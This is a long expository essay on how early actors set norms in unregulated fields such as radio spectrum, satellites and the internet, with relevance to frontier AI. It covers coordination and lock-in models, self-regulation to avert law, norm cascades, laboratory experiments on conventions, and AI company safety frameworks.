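# First-Mover Norm Setting in Unregulated Technical Domains and Its Relevance to Frontier AI

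## First movers, norms, and how to tell a protective rule from a self-serving one

First-mover norm setting occurs when the earliest actors in a new field establish working rules that later entrants have to deal with. It happens most easily where technology develops faster than legislation. The first satellite operators, the engineers who connected the first computer networks and the first governments to spy through those networks all had to decide how to behave before a parliament or treaty conference took up the matter. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, have similarly been writing their own safety rules since 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to build on those rules. In older fields, some early rules protected people who had no part in making them, while others mostly protected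 the first movers.

A first mover is an actor that operates in a domain early enough for its practices to shape the rules later actors face. A latecomer enters after the first rules have settled. The distinction depends on whether rules have settled, not on order of entry, so the tenth company to enter can still be a first mover if the first nine left no settled rules, for example because nobody copied their practices.

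### One road, several kinds of rule

A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how actors in a domain should behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines it as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and political scientists often start from this definition. Because norms concern what is appropriate, people who break one usually meet disapproval as well as inconvenience.

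Keeping left on a British road is about the simplest example of a convention, which Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, described as behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing. Each driver keeps left because everyone else does. Keeping right would work just as well if everyone did it, so this is a coordination problem, a situation in which everyone gains from following the same rule, whichever rule it is. Nobody need have chosen the rule. Young argued, using the history of driving sides in Europe as an illustration, that conventions often emerge from a long accumulation of precedents. In a country with no traffic law, keeping left would be a de facto rule, a norm with no legal force that actors cannot in practice ignore, because a driver who kept right would soon cause a collision.

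A technical standard, such as the shape of an electric car's charging plug or the width of a railway track, is a specification that lets equipment from different makers work together or sets a minimum quality for it. Standards are often harder to agree on than which side of the road to drive on. Young mentions that New South Wales and Victoria long used different rail gauges, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch. Both states stood to gain from a single gauge, but whichever gave way would have had to rebuild its lines. This is a distributional conflict, a disagreement over which of several workable rules to adopt because each favours someone different. It also shows lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become too costly. Economists have modelled lock-in formally.

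Soft law consists of written guidelines, codes or declarations that are not legally binding. *The Highway Code*, the official rulebook for road users in England, Scotland and Wales, contains both binding and soft law. It uses "MUST" for legal duties, which it is an offence to break, and "should" for advice. A driver must give way to a pedestrian who is already on a zebra crossing, but only should give way to one who is waiting at the kerb. Ignoring the advice will not by itself lead to prosecution, but a court may use it as evidence when deciding who was liable for an accident, so soft law can still have legal consequences. If Parliament changed that "should" to a "MUST", it would be codifying the norm, which means turning a voluntary norm into binding law. Spaceflight also has both binding and voluntary rules. A 1967 treaty binds states, an international standard covers debris mitigation,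 and space agencies have their own AI policies. These policies are not internationally binding, but *Space AI* (2025) notes that they shape expectations and can lead to later norms.

Customary law, the least familiar of these categories, operates between states. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a customary rule exists where there is a general practice that states accept as law. A common practice can be mere habit, as when drivers flash their headlights to let another car through without thinking the law requires it. A practice binds states only if they follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation.

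Three details in those conclusions affect who gets to write the rules. Companies' conduct does not count as practice that forms custom, so a private first mover can create a de facto rule but cannot create customary law on its own. A state's silence can count as acceptance if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state can escape a customary rule by objecting persistently, but only if it objected while the rule was still forming, so a state that acquires an interest in the matter later cannot use this exception. Kale's *Evaluating Customary International Law in Space* gives the standard example of how fast custom can form. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, other states did not protest that it was crossing their territory, and their silence established almost at once that sovereignty does not extend into outer space. The General Assembly put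 the principle in a resolution in 1961, and the Outer Space Treaty codified it in 1967.

### What "unregulated" usually means

Few technical domains have ever been without law. People usually call a domain unregulated when general law, such as contract, property, negligence and criminal law, applies to it but no legislature has written rules specific to it. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, has compared AI with outer space in the mid-twentieth century as "a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman (2025) replied in *Silicon Sovereigns* that neither was ever truly blank.

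The United States has no federal framework for AI. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examined 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to 2026 in which AI was central to the dispute, and found that judges mostly applied existing doctrines. Intellectual property was the largest topic, at about 29 per cent. Safety and certification was on the study's initial list of policy challenges, but the study found no litigation in that category. It concludes that outcomes depend less on where AI has done harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise.

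Some lawyers think general law is better equipped than this suggests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools, since manufacturers are liable for defects and users for careless use. But it concedes that even a detailed investigation, like the one after an Uber test vehicle's fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, may not settle whether human oversight, sensor programming or the system as a whole was at fault.

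Both points can be right. Liability law starts from an injury and works back to whoever must pay for it, so it copes badly with externalities (harms that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it) when the victims are scattered or the harm has not yet happened. It also leaves open what a careful operator should do beforehand, and early practice tends to fill that gap. Early practice may even acquire legal weight, because a court judging whether a company behaved reasonably will want to know what other companies do.

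### Three questions to ask of an early rule

A protective norm reduces harm to people other than its makers and places some burden on its makers, while a self-serving norm mainly secures its makers' assets, freedom or market position. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whom the rule protects, who bears its burdens, and whether its makers would still want it if they had entered the field late.

The rule of keeping left is easy to classify as protective, but it is not a very informative example because it protects everyone, takes almost no effort to follow, and is as welcome to newcomers as to anyone else. A better test case is Rule H1 of *The Highway Code*, which places the greatest responsibility on those in charge of the vehicles that can do the greatest harm. If lorry operators had written that rule for themselves, it would be a clear protective norm, because pedestrians and cyclists gain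 most from it while lorry drivers have to spend more time and attention.

Most early rules are partly protective and partly self-serving. Suppose a quarry company is the first to run lorries on a mountain road, and announces that loaded vehicles have priority. Loaded lorries stop slowly, so the rule prevents collisions and mostly saves the lives of people in small cars. It also keeps the company's stone moving on schedule while other people pull over. If the same company had arrived late, with two delivery vans, on a road full of a rival's lorries, it would probably still accept the rule on the steep descent, where a van that fails to yield gets crushed, but object to it on the flat. The three questions therefore work better when applied to each clause of a rule than to the rule as a whole.

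Whether a first mover would support the same rule had it arrived late is always partly a guess, since nobody can rerun history. But some actors are first movers in one domain and latecomers in another, and we can compare the rules they ask for in each. When latecomers adopt a rule, that is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because they may adopt it either because it is good or because it has become the de facto standard and they have no choice.

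A rule's effects don't always match its makers' motives. The designers of the early internet built its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how those choices embedded security weaknesses that shaped governance for decades, which could have happened without any bad intentions. Selfish motives can also have decent results. Pre-emptive self-regulation is voluntary restraint that an industry adopts to avoid or soften binding rules, and a safety rule adopted purely for that reason may still reduce injuries. Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain, can also happen without cynicism. A firm can sincerely believe in a safety requirement that, once it is law, only large firms can afford to meet.

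### Company safety frameworks

A company safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. It usually centers on a capability threshold, which describes something a model might become able to do that would call for stronger protection, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests its models against the threshold, typically before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards it named in advance, such as tighter security around the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it) or filters that block dangerous requests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these if-then commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*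 (2025), published by METR, a research group that helped originate the idea, lists twelve companies with such documents. Nine set capability thresholds, and all twelve describe safeguards for deployment. People expect the format to become the general rule partly because its first mover hoped it would. Anthropic (2026), whose September 2023 policy was the earliest, has written that it hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws. The other reason is that this has started to happen, with California's Senate Bill 53 requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks.

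At least one of these policies, whose stated purpose was to make danger visible, has given the company that wrote it a reason to under-report danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version had created a perverse incentive. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached it.

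### Four older domains and the evidence they offer

Satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, need positions and radio frequencies that do not interfere with one another, and the countries able to launch early occupied them first. A small circle of engineers wrote the internet's protocols, the shared formats in which computers exchange data, before the public had access. States and companies staked out metal-bearing areas of the international seabed long before commercial mining was practical. A few governments with skilled hackers were working inside foreign networks for years before diplomats began to negotiate over what states may do in cyberspace.

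Histories like these are valuable because they involve real stakes and show the order in which things happened. But there are few of them, and researchers tend to pick domains whose early rules lasted, because people remember those. Their lessons also don't automatically apply to AI. Chesterman points out that nuclear energy, the favourite comparison for AI, involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific, unevenly distributed materials, whereas AI is an amorphous term for things that are hard to contain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws lessons from the internet, but notes that AI developers can test in isolation and have more control over deployment than the internet's builders had.

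Formal models have the opposite strengths. Young's model shows that precedents alone can produce a lasting convention and predicts which conventions are most likely to survive, but it can't show that this happened in orbit or on the seabed. Laboratory experiments fall somewhere in between. The researcher decides who moves first, so there is little doubt about cause and effect. The drawback is that the players are usually strangers acting without legal advice and with small sums at stake.

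Statistical studies can cover hundreds of firms or standards at once, but they are prone to selection bias. Firms that join a voluntary programme differ from those that stay out, often in ways that would have made them safer anyway. The studies also depend on what was recorded. Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions they had collected with a public database of AI incidents and found that the two differed substantially in which harms they covered and how often, so counting only lawsuits would have given a misleading picture of the harms.

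The AI companies' own record is the most direct evidence but also the shortest. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks was still limited because most frameworks were recent, little public information was available, and no standard external audit existed. In February 2026, they thought it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would change company practice or actual risk.

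## Formal models of why early rules last and whom they favour

A formal model of a rule lists the actors, the choices open to each, and each actor's payoff from every combination of choices. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, an outcome in which no actor can do better by changing only its own choice. A rule that is an equilibrium can last for decades without anyone enforcing it. Four simple models cover most of the situations first movers face, and in one of them moving first is a disadvantage. The examples use invented payoffs, and only their relative sizes matter.

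### Two workable rules and a first mover

Suppose two countries, Early and Late, broadcast across a shared border and need a common plan for dividing radio frequencies. Plan X suits Early's equipment and plan Y suits Late's. If they follow different plans, their signals interfere and neither gets anything. In each cell of the table, Early's payoff comes first.

| | Late follows plan X | Late follows plan Y |
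|---|---|---|
| Early follows plan X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Early follows plan Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after an old example about a couple choosing between boxing and ballet. Jost's *Battle of Sexes Games* lists three equilibria, in which both countries follow X, both follow Y, or each chooses at random. In the random equilibrium, each country picks its favourite plan three times out of four, so the plans clash in ten cases out of sixteen. Each country then averages only 0.75, less than the 1 it would get if both followed the other country's favourite plan.

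Moving first is one way to settle the choice of plan. If Early builds its transmitters to plan X and cannot cheaply rebuild them, Late follows X, because doing so gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If Early could retune quickly, Late could build to plan Y and wait for Early to adjust.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner used this kind of game in a 1991 article, "Global Communications and National Power". He argued that states negotiating over communications mainly disagreed about which of several workable arrangements to adopt, and that relative power settled the matter. Scholars of international institutions had mostly studied cheating and mistrust, which better information and monitoring can reduce. In radio broadcasting and satellite remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, states did not agree on rules and the strong ones did as they pleased.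 States allocated the radio spectrum with little conflict until the 1970s, when new technologies gave some of them new interests and more bargaining power, which led to disputes over the old allocations.

In the game, an outside option is what an actor can get without the other side's agreement, and Late's is initially worth 0. Suppose a new technology lets Late earn 1.5 on its own. Plan X gives Late only 1, so it can now credibly threaten to walk away, which would leave Early with nothing. If the two can apply plan Y to part of the band, Late will need it to cover at least a quarter. At exactly a quarter, Late gets 1.5 and Early gets 2.5. Late may hold out for more, because Early would do better with plan Y across the whole band than with no deal. Before the new technology, Late could complain that plan X was unfair, but it had no reason to stop following it.

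Latecomers often have poor alternatives. Harvey Levin noted that developing countries feared the higher engineering costs of opening up new frequency bands for satellite communications. *Explaining Institutional Change*, by Phillip Lipscy (2015), applies the same reasoning to international organisations, arguing that members of an institution with few competitors have few outside options, which makes it hard to change who gets what.

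A rule can favour one side even if nobody moved first. *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (Farrell, 2024) describes the political scientist Jack Knight's argument about breakdown values, the payoffs each side gets when the two fail to coordinate. If Late loses 5 in a clash and Early loses nothing, Late will tend to back down. When people in those positions meet repeatedly, everyone comes to expect the weaker party to concede, and the expectation becomes an informal rule. One of Farrell's examples is the harshly enforced expectation in the American South, before the civil rights era, that Black people would make way for white people on the sidewalk. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that rules which evolve without central direction tend to work to everyone's advantage. On Knight's account, this is likely only in special cases, chiefly where people don't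 care which rule wins, as with which side of the road to drive on, or where neither side has much more power than the other.

Knight's argument makes early rules harder to interpret, because the first actors in a domain are often also the richest, with the least to lose if bargaining breaks down. A rule that suits them may reflect their head start, their power or both. The clearest evidence for a first-mover advantage would come from a weak first mover that still got its way. CORE's *Changing the rules*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives a hypothetical example. The people of Kellogg, a mining town, set the emissions limit before the mining company decides whether to stay. They choose low emissions and get a payoff of 159. The company gets 61, barely more than it would have made by closing the mine and going elsewhere.

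Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, thought it a mistake to ask whether states mostly face Krasner's kind of problem or problems of cheating. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states must first bargain over the terms and then enforce whatever they agree. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep a deal, but also more reason to hold out for a good one. In the broadcasting game, Late would gain from as many as thirteen years of deadlock that ended in plan Y if the plan will run for twenty years, but from only one year if it will run for two.

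### How a lead becomes permanent

Most rules gain followers one at a time. Arthur modelled this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published the final version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, newcomers arrive in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half of them, the R-types, prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning they improve as more people use them.

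Suppose an R-type gets 10 from technology A and 5 from technology B, an S-type gets 7 from A and 10 from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its payoff. An R-type will switch to B once B leads by three adopters, because that lead adds 6, which exceeds the difference of 5 between its starting payoffs. An S-type will switch to A once A leads by two, because that lead adds 4, which exceeds its difference of 3. In Arthur's notation, a and b are the starting payoffs from A and B, subscripts show the type, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds for R-types and S-types. R-types switch when B leads by more than (a_R − b_R)/r, and S-types switch when A leads by more than (b_S − a_S)/s.

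Until one of those leads occurs, each arrival moves the difference between A and B one step up or down with equal probability. Arthur showed that the difference eventually reaches one of the two switching points, after which every newcomer of either type chooses the leader. With these numbers, A wins three times in five because it needs a lead of only two, and the contest is settled after six arrivals on average. If each earlier adopter added only 0.02, the leads would have to exceed 250 and 150, and the contest would last about 38,000 arrivals on average. There is therefore very little time to influence the outcome when increasing returns are strong.

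Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive. At the moment A wins, a subsidy to B of slightly more than 1 would bring the S-types back. After fifty more adopters, the subsidy would have to exceed 101.

This sort of lock-in need not hurt latecomers much. Suppose an S-type arrives when A has 50 adopters and B has none. It gets 107 from A, and would have got 110 from B if B had had the 50 adopters instead. The serious losses come when the two technologies improve at different rates. Suppose everyone gets 10 from A plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and 8 from B plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A. The second also chooses A, which now gives 11 while B still gives 8. Each later person finds A better for the same reason, so B never gets started. The thirtieth gets 39, but would have got 95 if everyone had chosen B from the start.

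Arthur gave historical examples of both kinds. Some early clocks, including one of 1433 in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, and that convention died out after about 1550, presumably with little harm to anyone. The car engine is more contentious. Petrol pulled ahead of steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Arthur cited later engineering work suggesting that steam might have been preferable if developed as thoroughly, but this is hard to prove because nobody developed steam cars that far.

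The model leaves out strategy. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut prices to gain an early lead, as a company promoting its own standard might. Newcomers can't wait to see which technology wins, and their payoffs don't depend on who joins after them. With a technical standard, payoffs usually do depend on later adopters, and Arthur's 1989 article finds that expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse, since people join whichever side they think will win. But lock-in is not inevitable, because two technologies can share a market if the benefits of experience run out. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared a market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

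### When breaking the rule pays

In the broadcasting and adoption models, nobody gains by abandoning a rule that everyone else follows, but a party can gain by breaking a limit on harm. Suppose ten factories draw water from a river and discharge waste into it. Treating the waste costs a factory 4 a year. Each factory that doesn't treat its waste costs every factory 1, including itself, and costs a village downstream 10. If all ten treat their waste, each pays 4. If none does, each loses 10, so they would all gain from a limit. But a factory that quietly stops treating its waste saves 4 and loses only 1. It comes out 3 ahead whatever the others do, so the limit breaks down. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

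Going first is costly here because a factory that starts treating alone pays 4 to avoid a loss of 1, while its nine competitors benefit for free.

Repetition can make the limit hold. Suppose all the factories will stop treating for good once they discover that anyone has cheated. A cheat gains 3 this year but loses 6 in every later year, because it suffers 10 instead of paying 4. If there is always a one-in-two chance that the arrangement will run for another year, it will last one more year on average, and the expected loss of 6 outweighs the gain of 3. If the chance is one in four, it will last only a third of a year more on average, so the expected loss is 2 and cheating is worthwhile. Political scientists call this effect of expected later years on present choices the shadow of the future.

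Visibility matters as much. In the one-in-two case, if the others have only a 40 per cent chance of noticing a breach each year, the expected loss falls to 2.4 and cheating is worthwhile again. Fines can work even when the factories will not deal with each other again. The fine must exceed 3 if every breach is detected, and 7.5 if 40 per cent are. But someone must have the authority to collect it, and states have no government above them. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) pointed out that they can still cooperate tacitly, by negotiation or through international regimes. In Fearon's example, each side can leave the other's spy satellites alone because it knows that an attack would invite the same in return.

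That kind of retaliation works between rivals who can hurt each other. On the river, it mostly hurts the village, which never broke a promise but loses 100 a year when all ten factories stop treating their waste.

The village's losses play no part in the factories' decisions. Suppose each untreated discharge cost every factory 0.3 instead of 1. The ten together would then lose 3 from each discharge and save 4, so they would prefer no limit, even though each discharge would still cost the village 10. Left to themselves, the people causing a harm will protect outsiders only to the extent that they suffer from it too. Outsiders who want more protection need a way to make the harm expensive for those who cause it.

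### Restraint that keeps the law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that restrains itself to head off a threatened law. The firms first choose how much voluntary restraint to adopt. Consumers then decide whether to bear the cost of organising, and if they do, firms and consumers lobby over regulation.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 16 to an industry's neighbours and would cost the industry 12. A campaign for the law would have an even chance of success, and would cost the neighbours 4 and the industry 2 in counter-lobbying. If the industry does nothing, the neighbours campaign, because they can expect to gain 4 (half of 16, minus 4), and the industry can expect to lose 8 (half of 12, plus 2). If the industry instead adopts a voluntary limit that costs it 5 and is worth slightly more than 8 to the neighbours, the law would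 add less than 8 to what they already have. An even chance of that gain is worth less than the 4 a campaign would cost, so they don't campaign. The industry loses 5 instead of 8, the neighbours gain slightly more than 8 instead of 4, and nobody spends anything on lobbying.

Firms that adopt voluntary limits to head off a campaign for regulation make their opponents better off, so the opponents have less to gain from a fight. By contrast, a company usually keeps a rival out of its market by making entry look unprofitable. Maxwell and colleagues established conditions under which self-regulation, if it occurs, is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. This is because the public could still have campaigned, and would have done so if the voluntary limit had left it worse off.

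The neighbours' alternative to the voluntary limit was an expensive campaign that might have failed. If they could have got the law for nothing, they would have had 16, twice what the voluntary limit gave them. The harder it is to organise, the less firms need to offer. If the campaign cost 7, a limit worth slightly more than 2 would be enough to prevent it. If it cost 9, the neighbours wouldn't campaign anyway and the industry would offer nothing. Maxwell and colleagues also report that firms cut their toxic releases as membership of conservation groups rose, which fits this pattern.

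For the result to hold, the people harmed must be able to campaign, so it does not cover harm to foreigners or people not yet born. Those harmed must also know what the voluntary limit is worth to them. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules. The model predicts this, but it would also happen if people overrated the programmes. The limit must also last after campaigning stops, and the firms must act together even though each would gain by cheating. In a model by Jean-Etienne de Bettignies and David Robinson, firms in some settings do best by lobbying for inefficient rules and then profiting from behaving responsibly under them. Corporate responsibility can then raise or lower welfare, depending on how costly it is to capture the political process.

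### Norms that change what people want

Actors in all four models have fixed preferences and change their behaviour only when the payoffs change. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm life cycle in which preferences can also change. It begins with norm entrepreneurs, who try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and then a cascade, in which other states follow because they want to be seen as legitimate, to fit in and to be well thought of. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop debating it.

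Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December.

Power plays a different part in Finnemore and Sikkink's account than in Krasner's. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. The land-mine ban spread although the United States refused to join. Finnemore and Sikkink still accept that some states are critical to a norm's success. France and Britain, for example, both produced land mines and backed the ban before the cascade.

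The life cycle model also predicts that a norm's content affects whether it spreads, whereas in the broadcasting game swapping the names of plans X and Y would change nothing. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument by Margaret Keck and Sikkink that norms spread best when they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if it is easy to see who caused the harm. This could explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while a temperance campaign run by many of the same people did not. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, gave content less weight, arguing that these weapons are no more terrible than others that remain legal.

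Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will. A rapid rise in adoptions doesn't prove persuasion, because Arthur's model also produces one if each new adopter makes it more embarrassing to stay out. To tell persuasion from embarrassment, a historian has to find out why the late adopters joined. A cascade doesn't show that a norm is protective either, since the people who promote a norm always think it is a good one, as Finnemore and Sikkink point out.

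### What to expect in each kind of case

- Where actors need a common rule but disagree about which, the early rule should favour those who committed first or had least to lose from deadlock. Latecomers should comply while objecting, and the terms should change once they have a workable alternative.
- Where a rule becomes more useful as more people adopt it, a period of uncertainty should end quite suddenly. Intervention should be cheap before that point and very expensive after it, and the surviving rule may not be the best one.
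- Where the harm falls on third parties, voluntary limits should be slow to appear, because going first is costly. They should hold best among actors who can observe one another and expect a long future together, and they should cover the harms that those actors suffer themselves.
- Where firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation, restraint should increase when a law looks likely and weaken when the threat fades. It should go about as far as it takes to make a campaign not worthwhile.
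- Where a norm spreads by persuasion, weak actors may lead and powerful ones may hold out without stopping it. It should spread furthest when the victims are easy to identify and the cause of their injuries is obvious.

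## Laboratory experiments on conventions and early leaders

Models of rule-making assume that people respond to payoffs in particular ways. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying volunteers according to the same payoffs and watching what they do.

### Agreement without an authority

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online to play a naming game. In each round, software paired players at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and each player proposed a name for it. Both players earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though their earnings could not fall below zero. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, did not know how many others were playing, and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. According to Pacific Standard's *Whence 'Spam'?*, 510 people took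 part.

In some groups of 24, any player could meet any other. In each of these, a single name had spread to more than 60 per cent of the players by round 12 and to all of them by about round 22. A group of 96 agreed about as fast. In other groups, each player could meet only four others. Players in some of these groups were matching half the time by round 4, well ahead of the freely mixing groups, but their success rate never passed 75 per cent, and on average only a third of the players used the most popular name. Neighbours had settled early on local names and had little reason to give them up, much as New South Wales and Victoria kept their own rail gauges.

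Participants earned the same reward whichever name they agreed on, so the winning name had no advantage except its popularity, as Arthur's adoption model would predict. Chance may matter less in larger groups. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) found that separate populations sorted things into more similar categories as they grew.

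Experienced players do not necessarily pass on their old convention to newcomers. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, had pairs of people play a colour-matching game originally designed for baboons. The pairs developed rankings of colours, which they used to choose between any two. When Mohan and Biro then paired experienced players with newcomers, conventions formed faster but differed from those the experienced players had used before. However, a newcomer in a pair has as much influence as the experienced player, while someone who joins a settled group of 24 has to match 23 people who already agree.

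### How large a minority can overturn a convention

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a naming game played by 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the other players switched. In one case, a group that switched had only one more confederate than a group that did not.

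The model behind the experiment explains how confederates who make up a quarter of a group can overturn the convention held by the rest. Each player remembers roughly the last dozen meetings and picks the name most likely to match their partner's. A player who happens to meet several confederates in a short time switches to the new name for a while, so others come across it more often. If there are too few confederates, these players switch back before they can convert anyone else, but with enough confederates, players adopt the new name faster than they abandon it. Shorter memories make a convention easier to overturn.

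Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent across other studies and models. The size of the minority needed also depends on the old convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes naming games between copies of a language model, in which it took a larger minority to displace a name the models were already inclined to choose. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct models abandoned the name they were less inclined to choose without any committed minority.

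Unlike real dissenters, the confederates also did not mind losing money, which gave them an advantage. At the 2015 payment rates, each of six holdouts in a group of 24 would lose about 9 cents a round until others began to switch, but could earn about 34 cents a round by giving in. Latecomers who want a different rule have to bear similar losses for as long as they campaign for it.

### When a group keeps a rule that harms it

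A group loses nothing by keeping an arbitrary name, but some conventions start out useful and become harmful. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a convention of this kind in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They divided 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 groups, most of them of 20. In every period, players were randomly paired and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one and at random, players began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Everyone knew this was happening and how fast. A player whose colour differed from their partner's paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour.

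If a share *q* of the group has moved to green, a player who joins them can expect to pay *p*(1 − 2*q*) more in penalties than one who stays with blue, where *p* is the largest possible penalty. If *b* is the extra reward for green, a player gains by moving once *q* exceeds 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*. This threshold is 43 per cent of the group when the reward is 14 per cent as large as the penalty, and 30 per cent when it is 40 per cent as large. Some players must first move at a loss, in the hope that others will follow. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that enough players would do so if the threshold was below 35 per cent, and too few if it was above.

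| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on what most people now preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
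| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. Andreoni and colleagues had estimated some of its parameters from their own data, but it also worked on groups they had left out of the estimation and on all ten of Centola's groups.

Players who controlled the penalty raised it over time, especially after losing money in mismatches, although lowering it would have made change easier. The poll changed no payoffs but worked almost as well as a much larger reward, because people learned from it that others also wanted to move. First movers usually lost by moving, and even in groups that changed, most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

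By the end, nobody in these groups still preferred blue, so the old rule survived with no one benefiting from it. A first mover that still profits from an early rule would make that rule even harder to change.

### Whose idea of fairness a group enforces

Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, asked what rule emerges when group members differ in wealth or in what they stand to gain. They put 210 people into groups of three. In each of ten periods, members received points that they could keep or contribute to a common project. Each contributed point normally paid half a point to every member, so the contributor lost half a point and the group gained half a point overall. In some groups, members could also spend a point to deduct three from another member. The table gives average contributions.

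| Advantaged member | Others, no punishment | Advantaged, no punishment | Others, with punishment | Advantaged, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: all have 20 points | 4.2 | – | 16.2 | – |
| Has 40 points, may give at most 20 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Has 40 points, may give all 40 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 28.3 |
| Has 20 points, earns 0.75 per contributed point | 8.6 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 14.6 |

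Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group. With punishment, about 40 per cent of groups reached full contributions in at least half the periods. The remaining groups enforced rules that depended on how their members differed. When the rich member could give no more than 20 points, rich and poor members both punished departures from equal contributions, although the rich member ended up with nearly twice as much. When the rich member could give 40, both expected the rich member to contribute twice as much as the others.

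When group members benefited unequally from the project, each side enforced the rule that suited it. Those who gained more punished the others as if everyone should give the same amount. Those who gained less punished as if the members who gained more should give twice as much, which would have equalised earnings. This is the least secure of Reuben and Riedl's results, because the estimate for the members who gained less moved towards equal contributions once the analysis included groups that had reached full contributions.

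Reuben and Riedl also questioned 225 students who had no stake in the game. These students disagreed too, so self-interest was not the only cause. For groups of equals, 59 per cent thought everyone should give the maximum, but only 31 per cent thought so when one member benefited more than the others.

The experiment provides little evidence about Knight's argument that informal rules favour whoever can best withstand a breakdown, because Reuben and Riedl removed much of the power that Knight thought decisive. They capped punishment at ten points per target so that richer members could not punish more heavily than poorer ones.

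### Whether others follow the first contributor

In these groups everyone decided at the same time. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) let one member contribute first, in view of the others. Groups of four played for 16 periods, with 25 tokens each per period, and every contributed token paid 0.4 to each member. Contributions were higher than in groups without a leader, and higher still when the leader could exclude people. Whether one person led throughout or the members took turns made no significant difference.

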